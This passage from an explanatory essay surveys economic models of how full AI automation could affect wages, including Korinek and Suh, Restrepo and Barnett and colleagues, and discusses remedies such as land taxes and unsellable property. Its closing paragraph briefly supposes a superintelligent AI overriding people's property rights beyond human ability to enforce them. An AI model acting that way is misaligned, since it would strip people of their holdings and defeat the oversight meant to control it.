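In the main model, capital can grow without limit and its return never falls below 0.50. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that needs a fixed factor, such as minerals or energy. As in Korinek's earlier example with land, investors add machines only until the return just covers their cost. Here that cost includes a return for the investor (ρ) as well as wear (δ), for a total of 0.14. People and machines are interchangeable by then, so the wage is also 0.14. The wage falls to this level even if automation is slow, provided the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero.

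In Korinek and Suh's illustration, the fixed factor receives 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Those dates seem to require faster automation than in the business-as-usual scenario. If automation advanced by 1 percent a year and capital stayed at 4.6, labour would remain scarce for almost 80 years. The wage's decline to 0.14 could also take very long, because at that 10 percent share the last halving, from 0.28 to 0.14, requires about a thousand times as many machines.

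A wage of 0.14 is a tenth of the starting wage in the main calibration. It would turn $120 a day into $12, which puts a household of four exactly on the poverty line. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital never does more than one worker's job. If it did ten people's work at the same cost, the wage would be 0.014, and the $120 would become $1.20. In this version, wages can fall below subsistence even in a rich country.

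Automated research works in the opposite direction. In the main model A never changes, but Korinek and Suh also let machines do research that raises it. Growth becomes explosive when

(1−Φ)·(1−θ) < Γ

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and θ describes how much past discoveries help with new ones. If Γ is 0.5 and θ is zero, machines must be able to do more than half of the tasks in production. If new ideas become much harder to find, with θ at −4, they must be able to do more than 90 percent. Past this point, output goes to infinity within a finite time. The wage never falls below A, so it goes to infinity too, even though the labour share declines. Real output cannot be infinite, of course, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to limit growth eventually. They leave a model with both forces to future work.

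Their assumptions about saving already suggest what such a model might show. Households accept a return of 0.14 when their consumption is constant, and require two percentage points more for each point by which it grows. After a collapse the wage equals that return, so

wage = 0.14 + 2 × growth rate of consumption

At 18 percent growth, this again gives a wage of 0.50. With a fixed factor, steady technological progress would hold the wage constant, because investors would respond to each improvement by adding machines. Consumption would have to grow by 63 percent a year to bring the wage back to 1.40. Research could raise wages without limit only if growth kept accelerating.

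### Does better technology always raise wages?

In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) prove that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been doing. The 2017 discussion-paper version goes further, showing that better technology must raise the wage in an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Korinek and Suh's main model is such an economy, but its wage falls by 64 percent.

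The proof is short. Under perfect competition and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), workers receive whatever is left after capital has been paid:

wL = Y − RK

Better technology raises output (Y). If the return on capital (R) stays the same, the owners of any extra capital earn exactly what it adds to output, so workers receive the whole gain from the technology.

Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate, which keeps R constant. In Korinek and Suh's model, R rises from 0.16 to 0.50. With capital at 4.6, output grows by 0.66 on the way to the collapse, but payments to capital grow by 1.57. Wages fall by the difference, about 0.9.

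If R stayed at 0.14, Korinek and Suh's own formulas would give a wage of 4.2 with 80 percent of tasks automated and 13.7 with 90 percent. So the two papers' results for partial automation agree under the same interest rate assumption. But keeping R that low with 90 percent of tasks automated would take 89 units of capital, 19 times the starting stock. In the 20-year scenario, investors would have about 15 years to build it, so capital would have to grow 22 percent a year. In the five-year scenario, it would have to more than double every year.

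Caselli and Manning treat a rising interest rate as a hypothetical possibility, since they see no reason for technology to make people less patient. In Korinek and Suh's model, the rate rises even though people are as patient as before, because they expect to be much richer soon and so want a higher return for postponing consumption. The economist Herbert Simon had identified this exception in 1965, according to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). Simon, who also began with the fate of horses, proved a simpler version of the theorem and wrote that technology could lower wages only by making capital scarce and driving up interest rates. In a comment there, the economist Ben Moll said that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic.

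In the version with a fixed factor, wages collapse even though the return on capital ends up at 0.14, close to where it began, so the interest rate does not explain the collapse. Caselli and Manning also allow for this case, noting that if robots needed some rare earth, its owners could receive the gains instead of workers. They exclude robots that are identical to people or better, because human labour would then no longer be in limited supply. They wrote that economists would need a model of the transition for that case, and Korinek and Suh later built one.

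## What could protect people's wages, or their incomes?

If wages depend on the cost of machines, they are low only if machines are cheap to use. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which AI can do every job and computing capacity keeps growing. He concluded that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, even though their share of national income would shrink towards zero.

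### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it while its price stays moderate. Hospitality, literature and the work of judges may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too.

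In the model, AI can do any job with enough compute, which here includes the energy needed for physical work. AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage, and only supplementary work can remain entirely human. If only people grew food, for example, the harvest would stay the same while AI multiplied everything else. Food would become so expensive that owners of compute would move some of their compute into farming.

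Once AI does a job, a person who does it frees the compute that would otherwise be needed, so

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose producing $200 of output takes one day of farm work and one day of work at a power station. Before AGI, two workers share the $200. AGI needs 10 units of compute to replace the farm worker and 40 to replace the power worker, so 50 units produce $200 and each unit is worth $4. The farm worker now earns $40 and the power worker $160, still $100 on average. Another 50 units of compute would produce another $200 without changing either wage. As compute grows, labour's share of income tends to zero while wages stay the same.

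Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages either. If every job needed a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, and both workers would earn the same as before. But if only the power worker's job needed a tenth as much compute, that worker's wage would fall from $160 to $57, while the farm worker's would rise to $143.

The supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise owners would automate that work too. Restrepo expects such work to offer continuity but not rising wages.

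His proof that total pay doesn't fall uses a thought experiment in which some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce what they had produced before. If they were earning less than their old wages in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. No such gain goes unused in a competitive economy, so the workers must already earn at least their old wages.

This guarantee applies to total wages, not to each worker's wage. If replacing the farm worker took 1 unit of compute and replacing the power worker took 99, the farm worker would earn $2 a day, below the $3 poverty line. Retraining to work at the power station would solve the problem, but not everyone could do it.

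The proof also starts from an economy with no compute, and the model contains no other machines. Today's workers are productive partly because of their equipment. If they moved to a separate zone, they would need to take some of it with them, and AGI could make it much more expensive to rent. In Korinek and Suh's main model, people working without any capital would earn 0.50, the same as they earn after the collapse. Restrepo's guarantee holds there, but it doesn't prevent wages from falling from 1.40 to 0.50.

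Scientific research by AI could improve the outlook for wages. If AI also does science in Restrepo's model, technology grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of compute, and his formulas imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If that fraction were one-third and compute grew by 30 percent a year, wages would eventually grow by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent.

Pay could still fall on the way to that point. If compute is the main constraint, total pay rises steadily during the transition. If compute is already plentiful and AI learns one job after another, workers' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

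### Scarce compute and scarce land

The economist Noah Smith had already made an informal version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepted that AI might become better than people at everything, but thought people could still have well-paid work. In his example, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. If the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

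The example works only while compute is expensive. If builders added so much compute that a gigaflop cost $500, AI doctors would be worth hiring. A human doctor whose appointment was worth a fifth as much as an AI's could then charge no more than $100. Smith replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for compute, so its opportunity cost would rise without limit. Restrepo's main model supports a weaker claim, that the price of compute settles at a constant level above zero and keeps rising only if technology keeps improving.

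Even that weaker claim depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. In that case, doubling compute eventually doubles output, and each added unit of compute is worth as much as the one before. If production also needs land or energy in fixed supply, the price of compute falls as compute grows, and wages fall with it, as in Korinek's example with land.

Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails in this case, because a zone without AGI would compete with AI for the same resources. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still be at least as high as before, but that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

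The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell called the idea of a separate zone naive, because a powerful AI might use up the wood before people could gather any tinder. He still put the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70 percent before the discussion and 71 percent after it.

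Smith shares the worry about resources. When he reposted his essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he wrote that AI taking the land and energy people need was a greater danger than AI taking every job, so he favours some limits on data centres. He also doubts that energy will be the only constraint on compute, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. If chips stay scarce for reasons that don't affect food or housing, compute can stay expensive without raising the cost of living.

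### Work that people want people to do

Some customers might want a person however good the machine was. Restrepo treats this preference as a need for more compute. A therapy AI, for example, would use the extra compute to make up for its lack of a human touch, perhaps by being available at any hour and knowing the patient perfectly. Benzell offered a harder case, the Jewish ceremony of pidyon haben, in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. He argued that an AI by definition can't provide this service, but Fradkin thought it easy to imagine a virtual kohen.

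Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society could automate but chooses to leave to people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. The threshold in their main model also shows how much of it would be needed. With the starting 4.6 units of capital per worker, wages collapse once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, so people would need to keep the other 18 percent. A smaller share is enough once investors have built more capital:

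- If people permanently kept a tenth of tasks, labour would be scarce once there were more than 9 units of capital per worker. With capital growing by 18 percent a year, that would take about four years. Wages would eventually reach about ten times their starting level.
- If people kept a hundredth, labour would become scarce only after 99 units. That would take nearly two decades, and until then workers would earn the collapsed wage of 0.50.

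A fixed factor increases the share of tasks that people must keep, because investors eventually stop adding capital. If the fixed factor received 30 percent of output and its quantity were set at one, investors would stop at about 20 units of capital per worker, and people would have to keep about 5 percent of tasks. If it received 10 percent, investors would continue to more than 100,000 units per worker, and people would eventually need to keep only a tiny share of tasks.

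Priests, judges and lawmakers account for well under 1% of today's work. Teaching, care and entertainment could add much more if customers or governments insisted that people do these jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments strongly influence pay and the number of jobs in education and health, so governments could keep hiring people there and fund the jobs through taxes.

These preferences may also fade. Korinek and Suh point out that human judges could become hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. Robots might become so lifelike that customers could not tell them from people.

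A government could go further and hold back automation in general. Korinek and Suh simulate one that tries to make wages grow as fast as possible in their 20-year AGI scenario. For the first 14 years it does nothing. It then slows automation to 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, the pace at which wages grow fastest, and wages never collapse. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy loses almost 100 percent of what it could have produced with full automation. At that point, automating everything and giving people some of the proceeds would protect their incomes with far less lost output, provided that someone actually shared the proceeds.

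### Wages and jobs in late 2026

American data do not yet show a collapse in wages or employment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), but unemployment fell to 4 percent (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Real hourly pay was 0.7 percent lower in September than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*). In the extreme case of Anthropic's economic scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages end up 33.6 percent higher. The fall in cognitive wages depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts,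 and would be 42 percent if pay adjusted at once. Neither the data nor the scenarios test a claim about full automation. People still do most work, and the scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out rapid advances in robotics. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs can therefore look for work that AI doesn't affect, which would not exist under full automation.

### Living on capital

Unlike horses, people can own tractors and farmland. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, possibly to below subsistence. The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it may still be right. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it.

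Barnett and colleagues point out that most families already own some assets, and that in a much richer economy a small amount of capital could be enough to live on. Governments would also have far more to distribute. If American GDP and tax revenue rose tenfold, they calculate, Social Security could pay more than $150,000 a year to everyone aged 18 or over. Public social spending in developed countries has already grown from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent. They doubt that rich people, who have not managed to abolish progressive taxes, could stop this trend.

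How much capital would be enough depends on what it earns. The table shows the savings that would yield $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, without the owner having to sell anything:

| Situation | Yearly return after wear | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's main model after the collapse | 40% | $2,700 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario in 2030 | 8.3% | $13,200 |
| Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor, in the long run | 4% | $27,400 |

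The return is lowest in the version where wages fall furthest. Someone living on $3 a day today would have to save their whole income for 25 years to accumulate $27,400. Many people in rich countries also have no savings or owe more than they own. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation might live dreary lives or even starve. They consider this risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out most of the world's population.

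Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to Qatar's citizens and AI to its migrant workers. Qatari citizens make up about 6 percent of the workforce and have a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, while migrants do most of the work and are excluded from most benefits. But if a few countries owned most of the AI, people elsewhere might have no more claim on its output than the migrants have on Qatar's pensions.

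Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than enough to make up for labour's smaller share. But they warn that a falling labour share makes income and wealth more unequal, because capital ownership is highly uneven. They compare the danger to that in mineral-rich countries, where monarchs or a few oligarchs often control the wealth. Norway avoided this by putting its oil profits into a public investment fund. Restrepo suggests a similar approach for AI, in which governments treat compute as a public resource and distribute its returns.

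Even partial automation could require very large transfers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would take transfers worth some 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI. Korinek and his co-authors write that no past technological change has prompted transfers on this scale.

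### Taxes and property that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxes that would raise money without discouraging useful investment. One would tax the windfall that owners of existing factories and equipment receive when machines multiply labour. In the earlier example in which total labour doubles, a 70 percent tax on that windfall would restore the original workers' lost pay. The capital already exists, so an unexpected tax on its extra earnings would not reduce its quantity. In practice, tax authorities would have to separate old capital from new, since taxing returns on new capital could discourage people from building it.

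Taxes on land and other fixed factors avoid this difficulty, because nobody can respond by producing less land. They would also raise the most money in the case that is worst for wages. In Korinek's example, suppose that land receives 30 percent of output, machines do 99 times as much work as people, and the wage has fallen to $1 a day. Land rents come to about $43 per person per day, so a 5 percent tax on them would be enough to bring everyone up to $3 a day.

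But $3 might no longer buy enough food if machines had driven up the price of land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest a guaranteed income that governments would regularly adjust for the prices of land, energy and other scarce resources, so that it would continue to cover the same necessities.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest giving people property that they may not sell to AI systems. A family that owned enough land to live on would not need to worry about the price of land. But it might be tempted to sell, because people may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz compare the result of a ban on such sales to a "reservation" for humans in an economy dominated by AI. Energy is used up when people consume it, so they would need permanent rights to a regular supply. A ban on sales would not help people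 who own no land unless governments gave them some.

All of these remedies assume that property rights survive and that governments can still collect taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz explicitly make it a condition that superintelligent AI not use its powers to override people's property rights. They note that the people who set and enforced property rights have not always been the most intelligent, and that people could threaten to switch off the computers. But they warn that if the gap in intelligence became too large, people might be no more able to enforce their rights against AI than a two-year-old is against adults.
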